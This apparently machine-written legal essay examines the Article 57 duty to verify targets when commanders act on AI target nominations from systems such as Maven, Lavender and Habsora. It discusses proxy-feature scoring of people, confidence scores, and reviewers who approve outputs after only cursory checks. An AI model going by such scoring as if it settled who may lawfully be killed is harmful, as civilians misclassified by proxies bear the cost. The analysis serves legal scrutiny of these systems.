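# The duty to take feasible precautions when commanders rely on AI target nominations

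## What Article 57 requires and what an AI target nomination is

International humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight. Some of its rules require attackers to take precautions, before and during an attack, to avoid harming civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, states these rules most fully. When diplomats negotiated it, people found targets by studying photographs, listening to radio traffic and questioning prisoners. Software now does a growing share of that work and some of the checking.

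The duty to verify applies to each target separately, even at the new scale of AI-supported strikes. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began striking Iran, and in the first 24 hours US forces used a platform named the Maven Smart System to help hit more than 1,000 targets. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, that was ten times what was possible before the system existed. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

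### The text, clause by clause

"Attack" in the Protocol means any act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. A battery that shells an advancing column is therefore attacking, even though its side is on the defensive. Flying a surveillance drone and compiling a list of targets are part of military operations, but they are not attacks. The distinction matters because Article 57 sets one duty for operations in general and a longer list of duties for attacks.

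Paragraph 1 sets out a general duty for whoever conducts military operations to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects. It is the broadest and vaguest clause, and it applies even when nobody is planning a particular attack.

Paragraph 2(a) applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", including the commander who gives the order and the staff who prepare it. Under subparagraph (i), they must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, that it is neither civilian nor under special protection (as a hospital is), and that no other rule of the Protocol forbids attacking it. "Feasible" roughly means practicable in the circumstances. Verifying means establishing these points from evidence, not merely having no reason to doubt them.

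Article 52 defines a military objective in two parts. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A barracks that the army gave up years ago and that now houses families therefore fails the test, even if it met the test when an analyst entered it in a database. Article 57 uses "objectives" for people as well as objects. The people who may lawfully be targeted are mainly members of the enemy's armed forces, and civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

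Subparagraph (ii) requires planners to take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack (the weapon and how it is used) to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians. They might choose a smaller warhead, or attack when the building next door is empty. Subparagraph (iii) is the rule of proportionality. Planners must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

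Verification has to come before the proportionality assessment. Proportionality only arises for attacks on military objectives, as Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, so nobody can assess it properly until they know what the target is. A mistake about the target also distorts the decisions that follow. If staff wrongly believe that a house is a command post, they will choose a weapon to destroy it and weigh the lives of the people next door against a military advantage that does not exist. They may also fail to count the people inside as civilians.

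Paragraph 2(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Because the clause does not specify who must act, it also applies to a pilot or drone operator who sees children in the yard. Attackers must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Under paragraph 5, none of these provisions may be interpreted as permission to attack civilians.

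### Why the duty binds states outside the treaty

A treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but has never ratified it. Iran also signed without ratifying, and Israel has not signed. The case for applying the rule to all three rests on customary international law, which binds states generally because states follow it in practice and accept it as law.

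The standard evidence that these duties are customary law is a 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law. Its editors, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), cover them in the chapter *Precautions in Attack*. They list the duties to take constant care and minimise incidental harm as Rule 15 and find that state practice has made the rule customary. Rule 16 is the duty to verify targets, which Sari likewise treats as custom. But in listing the study's rules in *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, Henckaerts marks the duty to choose the least dangerous of several objectives as only "arguably" customary in civil wars and other conflicts that are not between states.

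The US government criticised the study's methods in 2007, so its list of rules is open to dispute, but the US did not single out the verification rule for detailed criticism. The ICRC describes the rules on the conduct of hostilities as existing mainly in the Protocol and in parallel in custom, which covers both international and non-international conflicts. This is useful for Gaza, where lawyers disagree about which kind of conflict is taking place. The harder disagreements are about what the duty requires, and nearly everyone starts with the text of Article 57.

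### One target through the cycle

Armed forces apply these rules through a bureaucratic process called the joint targeting cycle. Sari describes the version in NATO doctrine, in which staff start with a large pool of candidate targets and narrow it in stages. One candidate might be a warehouse at the edge of a town, which the enemy may be using to store rockets.

Before anyone looks at the warehouse, NATO's political council approves the sets of targets that may enter the process. The next stage is discovery, when somebody notices trucks arriving at night. Armed forces rely heavily on software at this stage because they collect far more imagery than analysts can watch. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the firm's pictures. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System,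 uses computer vision to detect and classify objects in satellite images and drone video.

In target development, staff locate and describe the warehouse, work out its function and assess how much it matters to the enemy. They then add it to a list of candidate targets. Software can match the warehouse's features against a profile of known rocket stores, or cross-check one source with another. Israel's Habsora system ("the Gospel") reportedly cross-checks sources, for instance to confirm that a flagged telephone is at a particular address. Staff must also ask whether the intelligence is accurate and current and whether the sources are credible. Sari thinks these checks are harder to automate, because judging a source's credibility is hard to reduce to formal rules.

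Validation is the legal check on whether the warehouse is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. Depending on the result, the warehouse goes on the Joint Target List, on a list of lawful targets that carry restrictions, or on the No-Strike List. Tools that corroborate a proposal across several data sources now also support this step.

Staff then nominate validated targets for the coming period of operations and rank them, reportedly with the help of AI in some forces. They also match weapons to targets, estimate the harm to civilians and assess proportionality. The joint force commander approves the final prioritised list. Before firing, the crew must still positively identify the warehouse, which means reaching "reasonable certainty" that the object they are about to attack is a valid military objective and the one the reviewers validated.

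That is the deliberate process, for targets that planners know about in advance. If the rockets turn up unexpectedly on a moving truck, staff use dynamic targeting, which applies the same kinds of criteria faster, less formally and often with less detail about the target.

American practice is similar. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), following an account by the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes an intelligence directorate that builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with no-strike lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches munitions to the targets, and a lawyer advises the commander. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for aircrews. Defense department policy still requires humans to select all targets. Because a target passes through several stages, much of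 the evidence about it can be old by the time a commander sees it, and conclusions from earlier stages tend to carry over into later ones.

An AI target nomination is a proposal to attack a particular person or object that software has produced or ranked. The term is broader than "nomination" in NATO doctrine, which is a late step in which people put forward a target that has already passed legal review. An AI nomination may appear as soon as the target is discovered, before anyone has done the checks that precede a NATO nomination, yet the two can look much alike on a screen.

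### What the software puts on the screen

The simplest output is a label. In Maven, a computer-vision model finds a possible target in live video or a satellite image, and a yellow box appears around it. Analysts remain responsible for reviewing the labels. A label such as "truck" or "launcher" describes a kind of object. It does not show who owns the truck or what it is carrying, and the legal test often depends on those facts.

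Many systems attach a confidence score to each nomination. A researcher at the Asser Institute, an international law centre in The Hague, warns that lawyers and engineers use "confidence" to mean different things. A lawyer who is confident about a target is almost certain that attacking it is lawful, whereas an engineer's confidence score is a model's estimate of how likely an object is to belong to a category, such as tanks or buildings. A score of 0.95 for "building" does not help in deciding whether the building is a school.

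Other outputs concern people and places. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) separates three stages in using such tools: legal qualification (which categories of people or things are lawful targets), classification (whether a particular person or thing belongs to one of those categories) and identification or location (which individual it is, and where). Wolf's examples are two systems that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. Lavender rated people as likely militants, and Where's Daddy? tracked them to their homes. Locating a person correctly is no evidence that they were classified correctly, or vice versa.

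Some AI tools also produce ranked lists. Once a Maven user picks a target, the system can propose and rank aircraft or other weapons for the strike, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, describes reports that the Pentagon's AI tools in Iran generated hundreds of target recommendations, gave their locations, ranked them by importance and evaluated whether striking them would be legal.

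Maven's newest output is text from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. During the opening phase of the Iran war, the model was Anthropic's Claude. Accounts of its role differ. Defense One calls Claude an add-on that helps the other parts of the system work together and does not directly recommend targets. CSIS cites Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency for geospatial intelligence, who describes language models that find patterns across thousands of detections, interpret the enemy's intentions and help develop courses of action. These accounts may be compatible, because a fluent paragraph on why a site matters is not formally a recommendation, but a tired officer could easily read it as one. The public record is much clearer about what the software can do than about how staff used it on a given day in Iran, because much of the record comes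 from demonstrations and from documents by Palantir, the company that builds Maven.

CSIS also concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgment, but the evidence it gives is about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. This comparison does not show how many of the proposed targets were correct, and the smaller cell has far fewer people available to notice when one is not. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that by September 2026 Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate military data systems. An analyst who wants a second opinion may therefore end up consulting the same data on the same platform.

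### Decision support is not an autonomous weapon

All of these tools are AI decision-support systems, which Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, define as systems that describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action to a human decision-maker. By contrast, once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies and selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The Israeli Harpy, a standard example, circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library and dives on the source of a matching signal.

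If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, the error can lead straight to a strike, but with a decision-support system a person has to act on the error first. Blanchard and Bruun add that autonomous weapons operate only while a mission is being carried out, whereas decision support can influence the choice of target from the earliest planning onwards.

The boundary is not always firm in practice. The Asser Institute's researcher notes that some systems normally operated by people can switch to an autonomous mode when the enemy jams communications. A human who approves whatever appears on the screen is also a weak safeguard. For this reason, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that people have been too relaxed about decision support. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, they find that such systems now help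 identify, select and nominate targets, and could leave humans little real say in legally significant decisions. Because the evidence is reported use, the details are open to dispute, but the risk they describe does not depend on any one system.

Lawyers argue about when the operator of an autonomous weapon must verify a target that the weapon has yet to find. The timing is clearer with decision support, because a person decides whether to attack a particular warehouse or a particular man, and Article 57 requires that person to verify the target before the attack begins. It is unclear how much of this verification the software can do on the person's behalf, so a commander who receives a nomination needs to know what more, if anything, the law requires before acting on it. If the commander also knows from testing how often the system is wrong, the more difficult question is whether a low enough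 error rate could take the place of checking the target at hand.

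## What it means to verify a target

How much of a commander's verification can be done by software depends on what verification involves, and Article 57 lists no steps. The drafters left them out on purpose. Sari reports that the ICRC told the diplomatic conference it had proposed flexible wording so that each party could make the rule more precise for its own forces. Sari nevertheless derives four requirements for attackers from the ordinary meaning of "verify", the drafting history and national military manuals.

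### The four components

The attacker must gather information about the possible target and the situation around it. A bridge, for example, may be worth destroying only while the enemy's supply route crosses it. In a 1973 commentary on the draft Protocol, the ICRC listed land and air reconnaissance as ways to identify targets. It considered an attack barred if the attacker had no information that a military objective existed or where it was.

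The attacker must also assess how reliable the information is. Collecting more of it is not enough, because several reports may all repeat one informant. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual lists a review of accuracy and reliability first among feasible precautions, and the Danish manual calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of each other.

Legal characterization means applying the legal tests to the facts. It is the only component that Article 57 states expressly, and Sari thinks the article puts the tests in an illogical order. Attackers are to check first that the target is not civilian and then that it is a military objective, although the Protocol defines civilians and civilian objects as whatever falls outside the categories of lawful targets. It makes more sense to ask first whether the person or object is a military objective and then whether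 any other rule forbids the attack. Both questions matter for an enemy soldier who has surrendered, because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces but the Protocol protects him.

Individuation means confirming that the person or object about to be attacked is the one that staff assessed. Staff can complete the earlier steps on paper at headquarters, using a target folder. In NATO practice, the crew's positive identification matches the target in the folder to a person or object on the ground. US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because planners had mistaken it for another building.

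Good work on one component of verification does not make up for a failure in another. Wolf imagines staff who gather extra evidence about a factory, weigh it carefully and correctly conclude that it is a military objective. To protect the pilots, the commander then orders the attack from a very high altitude. The crews cannot tell the factory from similar civilian ones, and they bomb the wrong building. Lawyers who write about verification mostly discuss the legal status of targets. Wolf uses this example to argue that the duty must also cover identification, because otherwise an attacker who had carefully established a target's status could lawfully be careless in identifying it.

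### Why the duty attaches to this target and not to its kind

Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but an operator must still decide whether the shape a sensor has just picked up is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Sari argues that Article 57 concerns that decision. The treaty text requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", meaning particular things. A 1958 draft already required that the objective be "duly identified", and the 1973 commentary called for identification "in a given case". The history is not entirely consistent, because the commentary to the 1958 draft also referred to targets belonging to a category of recognised military importance. Even then, someone has to establish that the particular object belongs to the category.

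International judges have also refused to accept a general description of an area or a group as proof of what a particular target was. Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general, stood trial at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik. The trial judges looked for credible intelligence that supported treating the specific target as military and found none. A bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was not enough. Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The appeal judges answered that the line between civilian and military has to be drawn case by case, and they asked who the people under fire in each incident were. Both men were on trial for crimes against civilians, so neither judgment is a direct ruling on the duty to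 verify.

*Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, the Israeli Supreme Court's 2006 judgment on Israel's policy of killing suspected militants, comes closer to the situation of a commander reviewing a nominated person. Judges Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch declined to declare the policy lawful or unlawful as a whole. The military must examine each case beforehand, an independent investigation must examine it afterwards, and the findings must rest on the merits of that case. Sari draws on another passage, which demands "most thoroughly verified" information about the identity and activity of a civilian said to be taking part in hostilities. An army can meet that demand only when it knows who the individual is.

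A headquarters may declare a whole class of people hostile, such as all active members of an armed group, after which troops may attack any member they positively identify. This is compatible with the duty to verify each target, because the declaration only establishes what makes someone a target. Troops must still verify that each person they intend to attack is an active member.

For the same reason, putting a target on an approved list does not fulfil the duty. A list records what staff believed when they last reviewed it. The UK manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation moves elsewhere, and it requires staff to keep reviewing target lists as new information arrives. The Danish and Norwegian manuals say explicitly that listing is not enough. Under the Norwegian manual, forces that lose sight of a person they mean to attack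 must identify that person again. Sari adds that NATO's validation stage examines the target as the folder describes it, sometimes weeks before the attack.

Some targets can lose their status as military objectives faster than others. A tank is a military objective by nature and will probably still be one next month. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which concerns autonomous weapons, gives the contrasting example of a civilian bus that had carried soldiers but went back to carrying only civilians before the strike. The bus was a military objective by use, so it lost that status when the use ended. For this reason, the ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives by nature. A commander who relies on decision support can still attack objectives by use, but the date of the evidence then matters as much as its content.

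### How software changes the work

Sari's components describe what the attacker has to establish. Wolf starts from the risk to civilians and asks at which points in the use of a decision-support system someone could wrongly become a target. Some of these points come long before any particular target appears, when officers and engineers decide how the system will work.

| Stage | What has to be settled | How a civilian or civilian object becomes a target |
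|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which people or objects, singly or as a class, are lawful targets | Lawyers misapply the law to a whole class |
| Choice of method | Whether soldiers, analysts or software will sort targets from non-targets | The method has limits that a slower one would not have |
| Choice of features | Which traits will mark someone or something as a target | Civilians have the same traits |
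| Classification | Whether this person or object has those traits | The software malfunctions, or the reviewer misses its mistake |
| Identification and location | Who or what is at the place of attack | Somebody else is there |

Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible applies at every stage, because a mistake at any of them can kill the same civilian. This makes more people's work relevant to the duty, including that of engineers who pick the traits for a target profile. An engineer may never see a nomination, but a poor choice of traits will cause the same error in every nomination the profile produces.

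In 2025 Wolf found little sign that states meant to use software for legal qualification. That finding may already be out of date, because the Brennan Center has described tools that evaluated whether strikes in Iran would be legal.

The separation between classification and identification is also relatively new. A soldier who sees an enemy in uniform classifies and locates him at once and does not need to know his name. A team hunting a named commander whom lawyers have already approved as a target only has to confirm that it has found the right man. Decision-support systems can classify someone from records before anyone knows where he is. Staff then have to find him and confirm who he is, so the same target can be both misclassified and misidentified.

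#### Proxy features

Most of the difficulty comes from the choice of features a system detects. Suppose people are lawful targets because they are carrying munitions for an armed group. A system that detects whether they are carrying munitions uses the fact that makes them lawful targets, though it may still make errors. Wolf calls this fact a legally determinative feature. A proxy feature correlates with being a lawful target but does not make a person or object one.

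Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and their uniforms are only evidence of that. In a war where both sides put their troops, and only their troops, in uniform, the evidence is so good that the difference between wearing a uniform and being a soldier hardly matters.

Wolf's other example is much weaker. According to the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, Israel looked for people who shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changed phones every few months or often changed address. None of this makes anyone a lawful target, and in a war many civilians move house and lose their phones as they flee. Designers therefore combine many weak traits into what Wolf calls a composite proxy feature. In an invented example with ten traits, someone who shows all ten is a target nine times in ten. *+972* reported that Lavender learned the characteristics of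 known militants and then rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100. The report's factual basis is disputed, and Wolf uses it only to show how such a system could work.

Combining traits may improve the prediction, but it also makes the result harder for a person to check. A soldier can look at a uniform again, whereas a reviewer who sees a rating of 87 has only a summary of many facts, none of which, even if true, would prove on its own that the person is a target. The system may also have learned to use a trait that nobody would have chosen. If most of the targets in the training data belonged to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another, the system can treat ethnicity as a proxy for being a target. It will then tend to flag civilians in places where they also belong to the first group.

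Proxies can mislead about objects too. Sari compares two Israeli weapons, the Harpy and the SPICE-250. For the Harpy, a radar signal defines the class of target, so detecting the signal is nearly the same as finding the target. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb with image recognition, compares what its camera sees with a learned appearance. Its reliability therefore depends on how well an object's appearance indicates that it is a target. A decision-support tool that labels satellite images has the same weakness.

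### A nominated building and a nominated person

In the case of the suspected rocket store at the edge of town, software has compared images from several nights, counted the trucks and matched the pattern against known rocket stores. It has given the warehouse a high score and placed it near the top of a list. The software has therefore gathered information and classified the building by proxy, using truck traffic at night as evidence of rockets. If it has also matched an intercepted telephone to the address, it has done part of the reliability assessment.

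Staff still have to find out how old the images are and whether the telephone and the trucks are independent evidence, or whether someone only studied the trucks because of the telephone. They cannot answer either question from the score, which measures how closely the warehouse resembles a profile. A wholesale bakery that loads its vans before dawn might resemble it too. The warehouse's legal status depends on its use. Without rockets in it, or a plan to put some there, it is probably a civilian warehouse, so staff need evidence from close to the time of the attack. They must also check whether anything at the site has special protection.

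The crew then has to find the approved building among several similar ones. This check is good at catching a wrong address, but it rarely reveals that a building was misclassified, because a warehouse full of rockets looks the same from the air as one full of flour. A crew can therefore positively identify the building that headquarters approved and still destroy a civilian object. Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting whom Sari cites, has pointed out that a single intelligence source may satisfy the formal procedure for positive identification without showing that the object is a lawful target.

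More can go wrong when the target is a person. Suppose a system gives a man a high rating because of his contacts and his changes of phone and address, and a second program reports that his phone has just arrived at a house. He now appears on the screen as classified, identified and located.

The records linked to a man nominated as a target may include someone else's activity. He may have bought his phone second-hand, or share an account with a cousin. Even if every record is right, the AI's rating shows only that he resembles known militants, and a journalist who interviews militants might have many of the same contacts. Somebody must still decide whether he is a fighter, a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities at this moment, or neither. The answer can change quickly if he is wounded or surrenders.

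The identification is correct only if the records belong to the man whom staff have named and he is the man in the house. His phone's location is evidence that he is there, but his brother may have borrowed the phone. If so, the strike will kill the brother, even if everything in the file about the intended target is correct.

A human reviewer can catch only the errors that the review can reveal. In the *+972* account of Lavender, the reviewer checked only that the proposed target was male, because the armed groups had no known women operatives. Wolf treats this as an extra classification feature that a human applies. It would catch women whom the system had flagged by mistake, but not civilian men. Wolf also describes a "human plausibility test", in which the reviewer looks at some of the underlying data and asks whether the result seems right. This test could catch more errors if reviewers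 had enough time and training and could understand the system's output. But a reviewer working under pressure is unlikely to reconstruct how the system combined many traits to reach its answer.

### Whether a human must do the verifying

Lawyers disagree about whether the law allows a machine to perform any of this work. Most have debated the question in the context of autonomous weapons, and not all of their arguments apply to decision-support systems.

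Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. On this reading, the law would allow a system to apply the rules if it could do so at least as well as a person. Jensen wants the standard to be the best application possible, rather than the best "humanly possible". In support, Jensen quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can help to implement the law of war but is not an end in itself. States had not agreed on any rule that humans must select targets, and Jensen concludes that no such rule exists.

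Jensen also borrows a scenario from Ekelhof in which a fighter pilot sets off to bomb a target that bad weather hides from view. The pilot relies on superiors to have validated the target, on the aircraft's computer to suggest when to release the weapon, and on the guidance system to steer it. The pilot never gathers intelligence or carries out a legal analysis. Such attacks are routine.

Ekelhof's scenario shows that no single person has to do all the verifying. The UK manual similarly places responsibility on anyone with discretion over how the attack goes ahead, from the commander-in-chief down to a soldier who opens fire alone. But in the scenario, a targeting cell that included a lawyer had already reviewed the target, so people other than the pilot did the legal analysis. The example therefore gives little support to the idea that software could have done it instead. It also shows how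 decision support could go wrong. If headquarters assumes that the software has checked the target, and the pilot assumes that headquarters has, everyone may act in good faith on a target that nobody has verified.

Jensen's remaining argument is a claim about performance, and it needs evidence. Jensen accepted in 2020 that technology was not yet capable of human-like judgment. AI has improved greatly since then, so an objection based only on what machines cannot do may not last. But a commander who relies on Jensen's view also needs grounds for believing that the system has completed the whole analysis for this target, and a label, a score and a grid reference do not provide those grounds.

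The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes the opposite view. On this view, the rules on attacks presuppose human judgment about the particular context. Humans must determine whether their attacks are lawful and remain accountable for those determinations, which "cannot be delegated to machine processes". The paper expressly excludes decision-support systems from its scope, so applying its principle to them is an extension, though a fairly natural one. Jensen quotes a 2019 ICRC paper which asked that the design and use of decision-support systems enable combatants to make these judgments themselves.

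One of Sari's two main objections is about timing. When someone launches an autonomous weapon to search for targets, there is not yet a particular target for a human to assess. If only humans may make the legal assessment, and it must concern a particular target, no weapon of this kind could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. It asks commanders to assess every possible strike in advance, and Sari replies that nobody can classify something that no one has found yet.

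This objection is not persuasive for decision support, because a human decides about a known target before the attack. The ICRC's principle is therefore easier to defend here than in the setting the ICRC wrote it for.

Sari's other objection is harder to answer. The ICRC allows machines to carry out technical tasks, but many verification tasks are partly technical and partly legal. A machine that matches an image against a profile, to a set level of confidence, is gathering information and assessing its reliability, and Article 57 requires both. The technical and legal parts are even harder to separate when the machine relies on proxies. Suppose the screen shows "rocket store, 0.93" and an officer concludes that a rocket store is a military objective. The officer has made the legal determination, but has relied on the software for the harder question of whether the building holds rockets.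 If the ICRC's principle reserves only the final legal step to humans, it protects very little. To be effective, it would have to require that the officer have access to the evidence behind the label and enough time to disagree with it.

Sari argues that Article 57 does not reserve any part of the duty for humans. The people who plan or decide upon an attack remain bound by the duty, but they may use machines to fulfil it if the machines meet the standard it sets for people. One of Sari's textual arguments is that the French version of the article uses a phrase that is not limited to natural persons. This argument is weak because Sari concedes that the English and Spanish versions are limited in that way, and all three versions are authentic.

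The Protocol presumes civilian status in case of doubt, and some lawyers argue that only a human can doubt. Sari answers that a system can apply the presumption by not treating something as a target whenever its confidence is below a set level. This works only for doubts that lower the confidence score. An outdated record may not lower it, because a model can assign high confidence to a photograph taken three years ago. If only a human might question the photograph's date, that part of the doubt still depends on the human.

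Under Sari's approach, people must do some of the verifying, other things being equal, where this is feasible and they would do it with more confidence than the machine. But Sari would let a system perform all four components if it can verify targets beyond the threshold of doubt and the military benefit outweighs any likely harm to civilians. This might happen if human involvement slowed an attack so much that its purpose was lost. Such a case is hard to imagine for a fixed building that has been on a target list for weeks.

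Dividing the work this way lets us ask who does each component better. Software may be better at detecting changes around a building across thousands of images, while a person is probably better at judging whether an informant has a grudge. The weakness is that each contributor may do its own part well while nobody notices that the address came from one source and the description from another. Sari recognises that the components depend on each other and that people and systems will often produce the result together. The commander therefore needs to know which parts of the verification the software has performed, on what evidence and how recently, and which parts nobody has done yet.

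## Which precautions are feasible

The law does not automatically require commanders to complete every part of the verification that they know nobody has done. Article 57 requires "everything feasible", and an analyst can nearly always think of one more check. Staff could fly another drone over the suspected rocket store, find a second informant, or wait a week and count the trucks again. Whether they must do so depends on the meaning of "feasible", a word that diplomats settled on as a compromise.

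### From "shall ensure" to "everything feasible"

The ICRC's 1973 draft offered governments two versions of the duty. Under the first, as Sari recounts, those who planned an attack "shall ensure" that its objectives were duly identified as military. Under the second, they had only to "take all reasonable steps to ensure" this, and the ICRC acknowledged that this wording would give commanders greater scope. Government experts had complained in 1971 that strict identification put too heavy a burden on commanders who lacked the intelligence to be certain.

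At the diplomatic conference, the United Kingdom backed the second version because "shall ensure" implied an unrealistic, absolute obligation. Belgium made the same point using civil law, the legal tradition of continental Europe, which distinguishes a duty to achieve a result from a duty to take care. A courier who promises delivery by noon owes that result, while a doctor owes the patient careful treatment but not a cure. Belgium thought an attacker's duty to take precautions was like the doctor's. The conference dropped the absolute duty and required what was feasible instead. The ICRC itself had said that an unworkable rule would make humanitarian law neither more credible nor more effective.

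Lawyers therefore call verification a duty of conduct. If planners do everything feasible and the warehouse turns out to be a bakery, they have not breached the duty. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006), then a legal adviser at the ICRC, writes that a state is responsible for negligence but not for a mistake that happens despite all feasible precautions. A commander who approves a nomination without reading it, and by luck destroys a real rocket store, has still breached Article 57.

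A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal wrote that a small number of failures does not necessarily show that precautions were generally inadequate. Quéguiner replies that each incident still needs its own review, and that an army must adjust precautions that have repeatedly led to civilian losses. Precautions that were adequate in the first week of a campaign may therefore be inadequate in the fourth, because by then staff know what went wrong.

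### What states mean by "feasible"

Feasible precautions are "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, "including humanitarian and military considerations". This accepted definition comes from declarations that states, including the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, made when they ratified the Protocol. Later treaties on particular weapons repeat it.

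When the Protocol was open for signature, the United Kingdom interpreted "feasible" as taking into account all the circumstances relevant to the success of military operations. According to Quéguiner, this seemed to allow armies to put their own interests ahead of civilians, and the United Kingdom added humanitarian considerations when it ratified in 1998.

Sari's list of legitimate military considerations includes the risk to an army's own forces in gathering more information, competing demands on scarce reconnaissance, and the availability of weapons. New Zealand's manual also tells commanders to consider how complete and reliable their existing information is. Wolf adds delay and a lower chance of hitting the target. A patrol sent to look inside the warehouse might be killed, or the only drone in the area might be protecting a unit under fire. Either would be an acceptable reason for not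 taking a closer look, at least for now.

What is practicable also depends on who is deciding. At the conference, Switzerland and Austria argued that the precautions could realistically bind only the higher levels of command. Most states have since rejected that limit, and Switzerland withdrew its reservation in 2005. The wider rule is workable because the standard is flexible, requiring much less of a soldier returning fire, who can check almost nothing, than of a headquarters planning weeks ahead. AI nominations usually enter at a headquarters, where a check may be feasible even if the pilot could not carry it out.

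### Weighing lives against military cost

Wolf offers the most explicit test of feasibility for decision-support systems. Most rules of war apply however expensive they are to follow; no state may bomb civilian homes because sparing them would be too expensive. The duty to verify targets is different because the definition of "feasible" allows for military considerations. Wolf takes the main humanitarian consideration to be the number of civilians a precaution would spare, and weighs it against the burden on the military. Under this test, if the benefit outweighs the burden, the precaution is feasible and therefore compulsory.

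Wolf compares what one more check would save with what the attacker would give up to make it, whereas proportionality concerns the attack as a whole. An attack could therefore be clearly proportionate while the attacker was still required to make the check. Wolf also says that the two sides need not be "balanced" in the way proportionality requires, though this leaves open how a commander should decide which prevails.

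Estimating the benefit of a check requires some idea of how often the system is wrong, so Wolf treats measuring its errors as the first precaution. Suppose a more complex set of proxy features would halve the number of wrong nominations but cause delay and require more computing. If two nominations in ten are wrong, the change removes 100 errors from every 1,000 nominations. If one in a hundred is wrong, it removes five. Wolf concludes that the law may require the change in the first case and not in the second.

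Some precautions make an army miss targets rather than lose time. In another of Wolf's examples, a system flags only people who show every trait in its profile. One in a hundred of the people it flags is flagged wrongly, but it misses half of the real targets. If the army lowers the threshold to 90% of the traits, the system finds more fighters but also flags more civilians. On Wolf's approach, the targets missed under the stricter setting count as a military disadvantage, which a commander has to weigh against the civilians that setting would protect.

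On a different reading, feasibility depends only on what was practically possible. Quéguiner comes close to this view, holding that an attacker must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to get the most reliable information possible before the attack. This standard does not depend on how many lives a check is likely to save. It also fits the word "everything" better than Wolf's test does. A planner who skips an easy check because it would probably change nothing has not, in ordinary English, done everything feasible.

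But this reading still has to take account of the burden on the attacker. Almost any check is possible for an army that will wait long enough or risk enough soldiers, so somebody has to decide when the delay or danger makes it impracticable. The word "reasonably" in Quéguiner's formula depends on an unstated judgment of this kind. The two readings differ mainly over checks that an army could manage but that would probably catch few errors. For those checks, Wolf's test has a weakness that the other reading lacks. Lives and hours have no common measure, so an army that values its own time highly enough can conclude that hardly any check is worth making. The original British declaration raised much the same worry.

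### A thousand nominations

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 buildings, and an analyst can compare each with a second source in 30 minutes. Checking all of them takes 500 analyst hours. Suppose also that the check catches 60% of the wrong nominations, though this detection rate is hard to measure in practice. If 100 nominations are wrong, the check removes 60 errors, at a little over eight hours per error. If only 10 are wrong, the same effort removes six, at about 83 hours per error.

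On the practical-possibility reading, the duty is the same in both cases. An army with 50 free analysts could finish in ten hours. If the attack can wait that long, the army must do the work whether it expects to find 60 errors or six. An army with five analysts would need 100 hours from each of them. If it has good reason to attack within two ten-hour working days, it can check 200 buildings, and the duty requires it to check that many. Presumably it should start with buildings where the evidence is old or families live next door.

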